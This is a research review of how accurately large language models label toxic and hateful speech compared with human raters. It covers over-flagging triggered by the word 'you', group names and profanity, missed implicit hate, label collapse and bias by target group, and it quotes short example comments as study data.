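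Suppose an LLM catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 tweets, 290 are hateful, and the LLM flags 261 of them. It also flags 1,994 of the other 99,710. So 261 of its 2,255 flags are correct, a precision of about 12%. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only 0.26% of the tweets that aren't hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on the same samples, giving it a definition of hate speech and asking for a 1 or a 0. It reached a high true-positive rate only with very low precision, as the arithmetic predicts for any labeller that isn't close to perfect. They told GPT-5.1 to count general profanity and merely offensive posts as non-hate. But their prompt was broader than the raters' policy in one respect, because it counted subtle or implicit negativity towards a group as hate, while the policy covered direct attacks and incitement.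 Some of the false positives may come from that difference.

Base rates also vary by language. The table gives the number of hateful tweets in each sample of 30,000 and the precision the imaginary LLM above would have on that sample. The last column gives the measured average precision of Perspective's "identity attack" score, which was the best of the classifiers in all eight languages. Average precision is precision averaged over all possible cut-offs, and a tool that ranked tweets at random would score about 0.003.

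| Language | Hateful tweets per 30,000 | Precision at 90% caught, 2% wrongly flagged | Perspective's average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 181 | 21% | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 151 | 19% | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 97 | 13% | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 76 | 10% | 0.08 |
| German | 74 | 10% | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 8% | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 5% | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 5% | 0.21 |

The base rate explains only part of the differences between languages. Perspective did worst in Turkish, even though Turkish had the second-highest number of hateful tweets and its raters agreed with each other more than those of any other language. Perspective seems to be poor at detecting Turkish hate speech. LLMs can also perform worse in some languages. *Explain the Flag* (2026) compared a detection system built on Claude with one built on Llama-based models, in English, French and Greek. Both lost precision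 in Greek because they flagged too many harmless texts.

These problems are easy to overlook in the usual test collections, which contain many hateful posts. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier analysis of tweets from the same day, found that detectors did much worse on a representative sample than on academic hate speech datasets in every language and country it covered. The detectors included small open LLMs such as Llama 3.1 8B.

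*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), by contrast, found few wrong flags. People checked 200 conversations between software developers that an LLM had called toxic, and judged only seven not toxic. The study calls this a false-positive rate of 3.5%, but in the terms used here it is a precision of 96.5% (the 95% interval for the error share is 1.4% to 7.1%). The sample came from conversations that a separate validator had not picked out for human review, so many of the doubtful cases had probably already been removed. The result shows that LLM flags can be reliable after this kind of filtering, but it does not show how reliable unfiltered flags are. Two of the seven conversations involved a user who was impatient about an unresolved bug, and three had comments in which someone's suggestions were discarded.

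### The word "you"

Haiku labels the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not when "you" is changed to "they".

Yue and Vance found this pattern throughout the news comments. They counted second-person words ("you", "your", "yourself" and so on) in every comment with a non-toxic gold label. Haiku flagged 12.1% of the comments with none and 50.9% of those with four or more, while Sonnet flagged 16.5% and 51.5%. A single human rater's false-positive rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

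Haiku flags comments more often when they contain more second-person words, such as "you". This rise appears within each of five bands of comment length, so it isn't just because longer comments contain more second-person words and more insults. It also appears among the 73% of non-toxic comments that no rater voted toxic or marked as an insult, a threat or anything similar. Haiku flags 8.3% of these comments when they have no second-person words and 42.9% when they have at least four. This doesn't fit the explanation that comments with many "you"s are a bit nasty and Haiku just has a lower bar than most raters.

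Comments that address someone also differ in other ways, such as by asking questions or disagreeing. To test whether the second-person words themselves cause the flags, Yue and Vance used a fixed rule to replace "you" with "they" or "them", "your" with "their" and so on, leaving the rest of the comment unchanged. They applied the rule to all 24,116 comments in the 5% sample that contained a second-person word, mixed the original and edited versions in random order, and had the models label both.

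Haiku's false-positive rate over the whole sample fell from 18.8% to 15.8%, and Sonnet's from 23.2% to 19.2%. The fall was generally larger when the rule replaced more words. In non-toxic comments with one second-person word, Haiku's flag rate dropped by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for two, 13.0 for three and 12.0 for four or more. Haiku had labelled "Dude, are you stalking him? Kinda creepy." toxic, but it did not flag the "they" version. The same thing happened with the lead-paint comment.

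The mechanical rule produces some ungrammatical sentences ("I bet them're wrong"), and a model might react to the bad grammar. Yue and Vance therefore also had Sonnet paraphrase each comment twice, once with "you" and once in the third person, keeping the meaning, tone and politeness the same. Among replies at least two levels down in a thread that fewer than 20% of raters had called toxic, Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases with "you" and 18.1% of those without. The mechanical rule had lowered the flag rate on such replies by almost the same amount, from 28.4% to 19.5%.

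The effect also works in reverse. When the researchers rewrote clearly non-toxic comments about "them" to address "you", Haiku's flag rate rose from 9.8% to 14.6% on replies and from 17.0% to 22.1% on comments that open a thread. The same edit changed the classifiers' flag rates by between −0.6 and +2.7 points.

Second-person wording is the best-tested trigger of over-flagging, because Yue and Vance could compare comments with and without it. Rewriting every "you" removed only about a sixth of Haiku's false positives. Haiku flags non-toxic comments that contain a second-person word 16.3 points more often than the other non-toxic comments in the sample, and by the figures above, the rewrite lowers their flag rate by an average of about 7.7 points. So a little under half of that gap comes from the words themselves, and the rest presumably comes from other features of comments that address someone.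 Haiku also flags comments without "you" about twice as often as a person does.

The rewrite also removes some flags that the raters agreed with. On comments they called toxic, it lowered Haiku's flag rate from 74.0% to 65.1%. Giving "you" some weight is reasonable, because an insult aimed at the reader is often worse than the same insult about somebody else, but Haiku gives it far more weight than people do.

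Other LLMs do the same. When the threshold for each of the study's seven models was set so that it flagged as many comments as the crowd calls toxic, each model flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words between 3.3 and 5.1 times as often as those with none. Changing the threshold therefore removes the surplus flags but not the bias against comments with many second-person words. Showing the model the comment that a reply answers doesn't help either, as the section on prompts discusses. Because replies contain "you" more often than opening comments do, the errors are concentrated deep in threads. A later section covers the consequences for research.

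The bias against second-person words also appears outside news sites. Yue and Vance asked Haiku each forum's own question, such as whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack. On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, it flagged acceptable comments with a second-person word 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than those without one. The gaps were 11 to 28 points when Haiku was asked the general toxicity question. Some of those flags may be right, since a comment can be rude without being hateful. But even among comments that Detoxify scored as clearly harmless, Haiku's false-positive rate was 3.8 to 12.7 times as high for those with three or more second-person words.

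In the chatbot dialogues, a second-person word such as "you" made no difference when the question was about toxicity. More than half of the harmless turns in those dialogues address the other party, so perhaps the word is less informative there.

### Group names and sensitive topics

The older explanation for over-flagging, that LLMs react to the mention of certain groups, goes back to models that are now long out of date. Zhang, He and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5-Turbo in *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024). They used three collections of indirect hate speech: Latent Hatred, *Social Bias Frames* and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups.

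They checked for over-flagging by comparing each model's true-positive rate with its precision. The true-positive rate is higher exactly when a model flags more posts than the gold labels do. LLaMA-2 and Mixtral mostly over-flagged on the first two collections. With some prompts, Mixtral's true-positive rate on Latent Hatred was 50 points above its precision. GPT-3.5 was close to balanced but slightly under-flagged.

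Zhang and colleagues give the news headline "vandals target black women Maryland home" as an example of a wrongly flagged text. It names a group and describes a hostile act, but expresses no hostility itself. The models did not over-flag in the same way on ToxiGen, where the harmless statements include one about Muslims who migrated to the US in the 19th century. The models therefore seem to over-flag when a group's name appears together with a sensitive subject, rather than whenever a group is named.

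This is weaker evidence than the experiment with "you", because Zhang and colleagues compared whole datasets, which differ in many ways, and didn't add or remove a group's name in otherwise identical sentences. The "harmless" tweets in Latent Hatred also come largely from hate groups, and its raters often disagreed, so some of the models' flags may have been defensible.

Researchers have since tested GPT-4o and the Claude 3.5 models, then GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most recently Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. These studies establish that newer models still over-flag in many settings, but they don't rerun the comparison of benign texts that Zhang and colleagues made. (How readily models flag comments that attack different groups is a separate matter, for the section on targets and speakers.)

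Wang and colleagues looked for topics that go with false positives, using an indirect method. They first tried asking GPT models why they had flagged harmless comments, but the answers were all much alike and said little about the comments. So they collected up to 5,000 short, harmless comments that a model had wrongly flagged, all without offensive words, and asked the same model to imagine who would write each comment and in what situation. For each topic, they then measured whether the imagined scene was closer to the topic than the comment itself was:

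topic index = share of comments whose scene is closer to the topic − share whose scene is further from it

They also computed the index for comments that the model had correctly left unflagged. If a topic's index is higher for the wrongly flagged comments, that topic is associated specifically with the model's false positives.

Debate, conspiracy and politics were the topics with the strongest links for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. Racial topics were, if anything, less common in the imagined scenes than in the comments. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer mistakes than the other two models, but its mistakes were the most strongly associated with particular topics.

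Wang and colleagues stress that an imagined scene is not a record of why the model flagged a comment. The sample answers in their prompt mention a politician, the news and a sports show, which may have nudged the models towards politics and media. The comparison with correctly labelled comments should cancel much of this effect, because those comments went through the same prompt. In a further test, the researchers put topic cues in front of comments and this changed the false-positive rate, so topics do have some influence on the label.

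The wrongly flagged comments that Wang and colleagues print include "Yes you are.", "Can you read?" and "I hope you have no children in school." None of these has an obvious political topic, and all of them say "you". Wang and colleagues didn't test whether second-person address makes flagging more likely, so it may explain part of the apparent association with debate.

A topic can also affect how LLMs label comments and still make little difference overall. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* sorted nearly 26,000 TikTok comments about immigration into 22 topics and found that LLMs over-flagged comments about border control. Classifiers trained on the LLMs' labels did the same. Border control's share of their false positives was four to five times its share of the comments, compared with 2.4 times for a classifier trained on human labels. But the topic made up only about 1% of the test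 comments (eleven comments) and about 3% of all disagreements between LLMs and people.

### Swearing without a target

Whether flagging a swear word is a mistake depends on the task. "The fucking train is late again" is arguably toxic if toxicity is defined as rudeness, but it is plainly not hate speech.

Ye, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Profanity as a cue*, use that sentence as an example of harmless profanity. They ran four open LLMs with between 8 and 14 billion parameters on HateCheck, a set of sentences that each test one specific ability of a hate speech detector. The models often labelled non-hateful sentences with swear words as hateful. When the researchers blanked out only the swear word, accuracy rose sharply, in many cases to nearly 100%. When they added a general swear word to the end of non-hateful sentences that had none, accuracy fell sharply across the models.

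The larger models were more affected by the added swear words, which seems to contradict the finding that larger models over-flag less. But "larger" here means 12 or 14 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, so the result is weak evidence about the big commercial models. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained specifically for moderation, was least affected. This suggests that training can teach a model to separate swearing from hate, and that increasing its size is not enough.

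Wang and colleagues split harmless comments into those with and without offensive terms, using GPT-4o-mini to sort them. All eleven LLMs wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive terms. But harmless comments with offensive terms are uncommon, making up only 1,381 of the 30,000 they sampled from Civil Comments. As a result, roughly half of GPT-4o's false positives across three datasets contained no offensive term, so filtering or masking swear words would not affect them.

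Tonneau and colleagues tested classifiers on Twitter and found that the largest source of false positives was offensive language that didn't target a protected group. They read the tweets in the top 0.5% of hate scores for each language, and on average 38% were offensive but not hateful. Rude tweets are so much more common than hateful ones that even a small tendency to confuse the two gives many rude tweets top scores.

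### Quoting hate and expressing it

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who writes a slur at another person uses it, and someone who reports that a stranger shouted the slur at them mentions it. A labeller that reacts to the words alone can't separate the two, and it will flag people who object to abuse along with the people who commit it. (Slurs that members of a group have reclaimed for themselves are a related difficulty, which the section on targets and speakers covers.)

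Tonneau and colleagues found that the classifiers' high-scoring false positives included tweets that quote or mention hate and tweets that depend on context or unusual spelling. They examined only the classifiers' errors in this way, so their analysis doesn't show how often GPT-5.1 makes the same mistakes. The vandalism headline that LLaMA-2 and Mixtral could not handle is similar to the tweets that quote or mention hate, since it reports a hostile act without endorsing it.

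People make this mistake too, as Davidson and colleagues' raters did with the tweet about the Redskins. Scoring against the gold label then penalises an LLM that correctly lets such a tweet pass and rewards one that repeats the raters' error.

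## What do LLMs miss, and how does the gap vary by category of toxic speech?

A model that flags too many comments can still miss many toxic ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 flags almost three times as many news comments as the crowd does, yet it misses about a third of the comments the crowd calls toxic.

The same happens on narrower tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on tweets about Jews and Israel, 17% of which human raters had labelled antisemitic. The best model was Llama 3.1 70B, prompted to consider a tweet's wording, tone and purpose before answering. On an earlier version of the collection, with about 6,900 tweets, it caught 78% of the antisemitic ones, and 67% of its flags were correct. So for every 100 antisemitic tweets, it missed 22 and wrongly flagged about 38 others.

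### Cautious models and blind spots

A cautious model flags text only when the evidence is strong, so its precision is high but its true-positive rate is low for most kinds of toxic speech. Lowering its threshold for flagging recovers many of the misses. Another model may flag readily in general but miss one kind of speech, such as irony, and lowering its threshold mostly adds false positives elsewhere. An overall true-positive rate doesn't show which of these problems a model has.

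How cautiously a model labels text can depend as much on the prompt as on the model. In *LLMs as Annotators*, Zhao, Siro and Hollink gave GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B excerpts from Dutch newspapers of 1890 to 1941. The models had to decide whether one marked word in each excerpt was contentious in context by today's standards. By majority vote, human raters called about 24% of the 2,090 excerpts contentious.

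When Llama got the raters' own guidelines in Dutch, it flagged about 57% of the excerpts and missed only about 4% of the contentious ones. With a simplified version of the task, also in Dutch, it flagged 17% of the excerpts and missed half of the contentious ones, but its precision rose from about 40% to 71%. The same change hardly affected GPT-4o, which flagged 42% of the excerpts with the full guidelines and 46% with the simplified ones.

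The Dutch results also show that both models, though they over-flag overall, flag some words less often than people do. Zhao and colleagues compared how often people and the models flagged each of the 88 marked words, using the prompt on which the models did best overall. GPT-4o flagged 44 words more often than people did, 33 equally often and 11 less often. Llama flagged 52 words more often and 13 less often.

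### Implicit hate and coded terms

Implicit hate may be easy for LLMs to miss because it often contains no word that would alarm a reader. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Latent Hatred tweets using F1, which combines precision and the true-positive rate and is low if either is low. Gemini's F1, averaged over the hateful and non-hateful classes, was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a small classifier trained on the same corpus.

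The gap was much wider when the task was to name the type of implicit hate. The corpus has six types: incitement, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes, threats and white grievance (the complaint that white people are the real victims). Gemini's average F1 was 0.26, compared with 0.51 for the trained classifier. The classifier had the advantage of learning from thousands of tweets how these raters applied the labels, while Gemini was given only the tweet and the label names. A tweet can also be ironic and repeat a stereotype, but the task allows only one type, so Gemini could have noticed the hostility and still scored low. Even so, its labels would be a poor basis for a study of, say, how threats differ from stereotypes. Today's models are well ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash and may do better.

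Brook and Markov's main experiment suggests that not knowing what a term refers to is only part of why a model misses coded hate. They asked Gemini to write neutral background on each tweet, covering the people, events and implied meanings, without telling it that the task was about hate speech. Adding this background to the trained classifier's input raised its F1 from 0.72 to 0.75. So Gemini could supply useful background for a task on which its own labels scored only 0.70.

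The background also caused new errors. One tweet warned readers about what becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right movement, does to a person's life. The classifier correctly let it pass at first, but flagged it when the background explained the term and linked it to hateful ideologies. Knowing what a coded term means isn't enough to tell whether the writer is using it, explaining it or warning against it. The classifier also stopped flagging "Yes kill all Christians" when a long, neutral explanation was added. In total, adding background made the classifier miss 158 hateful tweets it had previously caught and wrongly flag 187 others it had let pass.

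### Figurative language and older meanings

Zhao and colleagues read 50 of the Dutch excerpts to see where GPT-4o and the raters disagreed. The raters labelled two of them clearly harmful, but GPT-4o did not. Both excerpts used *lilliputter*, a word also applied to people with dwarfism, as a figure of speech. One used it for a small institution, and the other for how small people look beside the tower of Pisa.

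GPT-4o made the opposite mistake with some words that referred to things. It often flagged *primitief* ("primitive") when the word described a plantation's condition, and *koppensneller* ("headhunter") when it named a type of knife. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on the word itself and too little on its context.

Words whose meanings have changed fit this explanation less well. *Marron* can refer to people who escaped slavery, but in some excerpts it meant "brown". *Homo* sometimes had its older meaning of "human". People flagged these uses more often than GPT-4o did. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models don't recognise historical changes in meaning, but they also suggest that some raters may not have known the older meanings. The second explanation seems more likely for these excerpts, because a model that reacted only to the word would have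 flagged *marron* wherever it appeared. GPT-4o was probably right not to flag *marron* where it meant "brown", although this counts as a miss when its labels are compared with the human ones.

### Hate in the form of news

In the antisemitism study, Patel and colleagues examined 260 tweets that all eight models had labelled differently from the human raters. Most of the antisemitic tweets that the models missed quoted somebody or reported an event. One said that the broadcaster France 24 had fired a Palestinian journalist for supporting her people's cause and exposing Israel's crimes. Most of the wrongly flagged tweets contained offensive language or stereotypes, or had a harsh tone. The models also flagged a tweet in which a typing error had turned "likes" into a slur for Jews.

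This seems to contradict the earlier finding that labellers wrongly flag people who quote or report hate. The prompt may explain the difference, because it included instructions to look for quotations and news reports and to check whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. These instructions could help a model avoid flagging genuine reports, but they could also lead it to miss hostile posts written like reports.

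The raters could also open links and look at images and replies, while the models saw only the text. In some of the misses, the model's explanation included a request for more context, and Patel and colleagues agreed that the text alone wasn't enough. Even a much better model would probably make these mistakes unless it had the same material as the raters.

### Which categories do LLMs miss most?

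*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) compared five categories of harmful content in posts about the 2024 US election. Six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled nearly 100,000 posts, and three crowd workers labelled each of 1,000 posts. A post could belong to several categories or none. The true-positive rate in the table is for the majority vote of three LLMs, averaged over the possible sets of three.

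| Category | Flag rates of the six LLMs | Average kappa between two workers | LLMs' true-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speculation | 33–59% | 0.21 | 85% |
| Conspiracy | 17–27% | 0.43 | 81% |
| Hate speech | 4–9% | 0.32 | 64% |
| Sensationalism | 19–39% | 0.23 | 62% |
| Satire | 4–8% | 0.16 | 49% |

The high figure for speculation is weak evidence that the models can identify it. A model that applies a label to half of all posts will catch most of the posts that people give that label, whether or not it can identify the category reliably. The result for conspiracy is better, because the models used that label much less often and still caught four in five of the posts that people gave it.

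The models caught 64% of the hate speech and about half of the satire, but the workers often disagreed about these categories too. With only three workers per post, one changed vote could often change the gold label. The definition of hate speech was also unusual because it included false statements that damage someone's reputation. A model that relied on the ordinary meaning of "hate speech" would not flag such posts, so the 64% probably understates how well the models recognise hate speech in the usual sense.

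### Why LLMs hold back on genocide

The nine LLMs in Sachdeva and Boudol's survey were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicts, but mostly less likely to mark dehumanisation, violence or genocide.

"More reluctant" here means relative to the model's own usual tendency to flag. All nine models flag more readily than the median person, so a model could be unusually reluctant on the violence question and still answer it much as people do. The LLMs' answers matched the median human answer well on violence, with an average weighted kappa of 0.87, and less well on dehumanisation, at 0.73.

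Sachdeva and Boudol describe two comments on which people and LLMs differed greatly:

- One swears at an immigrant and tells them to learn the language. Of the human raters, 65% called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine LLMs did.
- The other is about violent acts against disabled people. About 88% of the people and eight of the nine LLMs called it violent. But 75% of the people also said that it called for genocide, and only one LLM agreed.

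These two comments suggest that the LLMs read the severe questions more literally than the human raters did. The genocide question asks whether the comment calls for the deliberate killing of a large group of people from the targeted group, and a comment can be violent without calling for that. Many of the human raters may have used the question to express how terrible they found the comment. If so, the LLMs answered the question as written more accurately, while the human ratings were a better measure of how hateful the comment felt. Both comments come from the largest disagreements, so they don't show how common this pattern is.

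The LLMs readily say yes to the general question, even though its definition is fairly demanding. It requires hostile language aimed at someone because of an innate characteristic, so a literal reading doesn't explain why they say yes so readily. Sachdeva and Boudol think the LLMs tend to say yes whenever negative language appears near the name of a targeted group. They suspect that safety training (training that discourages a model from producing harmful content) is the cause, but they didn't test this.

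The literal reading may also help explain why the LLMs' thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order. When thresholds are out of order, at least one of the five answers is never the most likely, however hateful the comment is. If a model treats "does this call for killing?" as a factual question, it will rarely choose the middle answers. The questions on sentiment, respect, humiliation and attacking or defending worked as intended, while those on insult and status each had one step out of order.

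Disordered thresholds aren't unique to LLMs. On the human scale, the questions on status, dehumanisation and violence keep only two answer options, like the one on genocide. But a researcher who averages LLM answers on a five-point violence scale is treating the gaps between answers as meaningful when they aren't.

### The border between offensive and hateful

Many studies sort comments into normal, offensive and hateful, so a labeller can misplace the line between normal and offensive or the one between offensive and hateful. The scale Sachdeva and Boudol built from the LLMs' answers alone suggests that LLMs draw the second line lower than people do. The questions on respect, insult and attack were spaced much as they were on the human scale, but the hate speech question was lower relative to the others, so a milder comment was enough for LLMs to answer yes.

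Mislabelling even a small share of offensive posts as hateful matters when offensive posts greatly outnumber hateful ones. Of every 1,000 tweets in Davidson and colleagues' collection, about 50 are hate speech and 760 are offensive but not hateful. Suppose an LLM labels every tweet correctly except for one in ten of the offensive ones, which it labels hateful. It would then label 126 tweets as hateful, and only about 40% of those would be hate speech by the gold labels. The model would still agree with the gold labels on more than 92% of all the tweets.

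LLMs don't always shift the border in this direction. On Yue and Vance's Reddit posts, Haiku clearly separated toxicity from hate speech and labelled fewer posts as hate speech than the annotators did. But the annotators saw whole conversations, which may have revealed hate that Haiku couldn't see in a single post. The Reddit result shows that such a difference in context can outweigh the shift in the border. Sachdeva and Boudol's human raters and LLMs both judged single comments, so their result is better evidence about the border.

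### When many labels collapse into a few

LLMs under-flagged much more in *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Bengali comments from six social media platforms. Four LLMs labelled each comment's topic, its sentiment, and whether it was hateful or sarcastic. People labelled 500 of the comments using the same instructions. The table shows how many of the 500 received each label.

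| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Negative sentiment | 90 | 231 | 23 | 29 | 19 |
| Neutral sentiment | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Topic "other" | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok put most comments under the least informative labels, a pattern that Pramanik and colleagues call label collapse. People assigned one of the seven specific topics, such as sport or the economy, to 209 comments, but ChatGPT did so for 73. ChatGPT flagged nine comments as hateful, so it missed at least 37 of the 46 hateful comments. According to Pramanik and colleagues, the four models missed about 80% on average.

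Collapsed labels can look reliable when judged by raw agreement. All four models also labelled the same fifth of the full collection of more than 58,000 comments. Their raw agreement was very high because they almost always agreed that a comment was not sarcastic. But the four never all called the same comment sarcastic, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was −0.001, which means they agreed no more than they would have by chance.

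Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions, which told labellers to choose "no", "neutral" or "other" when they were unsure. This probably contributed, but the human labellers had the same instructions and still found far more hate. The models may have been unsure more often, perhaps because they are weaker in Bengali than in English. Running the same prompt without the rule would show how much of the models' shortfall the rule causes.

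Claude was an exception to the pattern. It called 231 comments negative, more than twice as many as people did, and used "neutral" much less often. Yet it flagged only 26 comments as hateful, fewer than people did.

### Do safety-trained models drift towards neutral labels?

Some researchers think that safety training pushes models towards neutral labels. Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, studied posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about the war in Ukraine. In earlier work, GPT-3.5 had labelled most of these posts neutral, while experts who read them closely judged most to be pro-Russian. Rogers and Zhang gave the same posts and prompt to four open models (Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon 7B), and all four also labelled most of the posts neutral.

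The study measured the strength of each model's safeguards using an earlier test of how often the models refused to complete prompts that invite stereotypes, such as "why do older men". Llama had the strongest safeguards, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. The models' tendency to choose "neutral" followed the same order. But the models differed only slightly in their labelling despite large differences in their safeguards, and four models would match a given order by chance one time in 24.

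The task may also have favoured the "neutral" label. The prompt defined neutral posts as factual updates that don't assign blame. One post that the experts labelled pro-Russian reported that Hungary had refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. On its own, the post fits the definition of neutral. The experts could see it as part of a wider pattern of pro-Russian posts, which is hard to recognise from a single post.

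The over-flagging evidence counts against a general drift towards neutral labels. If safety training made models choose the mildest label on every question, Haiku would under-flag news comments, and the nine LLMs in the hate speech survey would rate comments as less hateful than people do. Instead, Haiku over-flags and the nine LLMs rate comments as more hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol even suspect that safety training makes models too quick to label speech as hateful.

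Both effects could be real if safety training teaches a model to avoid whichever answer seems riskier. The riskier answer might be taking a side when the question is about a war, and failing to flag an insult when the question is about an insult. This would fit the results for the Weibo posts and the news comments, but neither study tested it. The Bengali results fit it less well. Three of the four models missed most of the hate, but they had been told to say "no" when in doubt. A direct test would compare one model's labels for the same comments before and after its safety training.

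## Does the gap depend on who is targeted or who is speaking?

An overall error rate averages over comments about many groups, written by many kinds of people. An LLM labeller could match human raters on average and still flag hate against Muslims more readily than hate against gay people, or flag comments by Black writers more often than comments by white writers. People also disagree about toxicity, and an LLM might agree with some groups of raters more than others. A labeller can have any one of these biases without the other two, so each needs its own test.

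### Comments about different groups

Sachdeva and Boudol estimated how the severity of each of nine LLMs changes with the group under attack. Their Rasch model included a term for each pairing of an LLM with one of 14 target groups, and 82 of these 126 terms were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 13, even at the loosest significance level marked in the paper (10%).

Each term can be read as an odds ratio. A ratio above 1 means that the LLM has a higher bar than usual for choosing a more hateful answer for that group, and a ratio below 1 means a lower one. If the LLM would otherwise be equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, a ratio of 0.8 raises its odds of choosing the more hateful one from 1 to 1.25, a probability of 56%.

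All nine LLMs had a lower bar than usual for labelling comments about Muslims toxic, and most had a lower bar for comments about Jews. The bar was generally higher for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable LLMs generally had a higher bar, while the less capable ones all had a lower one. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most statistically significant terms for target group, so they were the most sensitive to who was targeted.

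The LLMs flag comments more readily than people do overall, so a higher threshold for flagging comments about gay people could bring the LLMs closer to human raters. But the shifts distort comparisons between groups. A study that used these LLMs to compare hate against Muslims with hate against gay people would find relatively more hate against Muslims than human raters would.

The human ratings are an imperfect standard for comparing target groups. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, found widespread biases among human raters that depend on the target's characteristics. The Rasch model corrects for raters who are strict or lenient overall, but not for those who are particularly lenient about hostility to one group. If many raters underrated hostility to Muslims, an LLM that treated all groups alike would appear to have a lower threshold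 for flagging hostility to Muslims than to other groups.

Group differences can also change from one corpus to the next. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services against human labels in 2024. One measure was the probability that a service gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is chance. For each group, half of the test posts were about that group and half came from the whole corpus. The table shows the results for OpenAI's service on the groups that all three corpora cover.

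| Target group | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian people | 80% | 84% | 86% |
| Black people | 73% | 88% | 87% |
| Jews | 77% | 93% | 86% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 72% | 95% | 86% |
| Muslims | 74% | 93% | 85% |
| Women | 79% | 86% | 82% |

LGBTQIA+ people rank last on Civil Comments and first on HateXplain, and on ToxiGen the groups hardly differ. Sachdeva and Boudol's pattern comes from a single corpus, so it may not hold elsewhere either. On ToxiGen statements about Jews, Google's service scored 49% on the same measure and flagged 385 of 400 statements, although only 200 were toxic.

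### The same sentence about 125 groups

People write different things about Muslims than about gay people, so a comparison of real comments can't fully separate the effect of the target from the effect of the wording. To avoid this problem, Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, inserted 125 groups into templates such as "All [group] are criminals", with or without a call to action. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, and positive and neutral sentences brought the total to over 1.3 million.

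Seven systems scored the sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 rated each sentence from 1 to 10 and labelled it "flag" or "safe", without being given a definition of hate speech. The other three were Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the hateful sentences scored 0.82 on average when they were about groups defined by sexual orientation, 0.79 for race, 0.74 for religion, 0.56 for education and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Much of this difference is expected, because groups such as college students aren't usually protected. The choice of names also matters, since five of the eight names in the sexual orientation category appear to be slurs, which would raise its average regardless of how the systems rate the group itself.

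The systems also scored identical sentences differently. Sentences about Christians scored 0.97 with Mistral's moderation service and 0.59 with GPT-4o. Scores for sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 with Mistral's. Part of this spread arises because the moderation services return their confidence that a text contains prohibited speech, while the LLMs rated how extreme the text was.

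Comparing groups within one system avoids the problem of different systems using different units. For each LLM and group, Fasching and Lelkes estimated the threshold, the score at which the verdict switches from safe to flag. Mistral Large's threshold was about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had a threshold of effectively zero for some of the worst slurs, because they flagged nearly every sentence that contained one. The two moderation services each had a single threshold for all groups, about 0.40 for OpenAI's and 0.63 for Mistral's, but the targeted group still affected the score.

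An LLM can give two comments the same rating but label one "safe" and the other "flag", depending on the group involved. A researcher who collects ratings and applies one cutoff to all of them will therefore flag different comments from one who asks the same LLM for a yes or no, and some groups will gain or lose by that choice.

Fasching and Lelkes had no human labels for their sentences, so their results show how far the systems differ from each other but not which is closest to people's judgements. They have begun to compare the systems with human perceptions, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

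Some of the positive sentences contained slurs, as in "All [slur] are great people". When the slur referred to Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. It is hard to say which is right without knowing who is speaking.

### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them and use it with pride or affection, but the same word from an outsider can still be an attack. When the label depends on whether the speaker belongs to the group, a labeller that sees only the text may not have enough information to choose it.

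Older tools did badly with communities that talk this way. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, who ran tweets by prominent US drag queens through a widely used toxicity scorer. The scorer rated many of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

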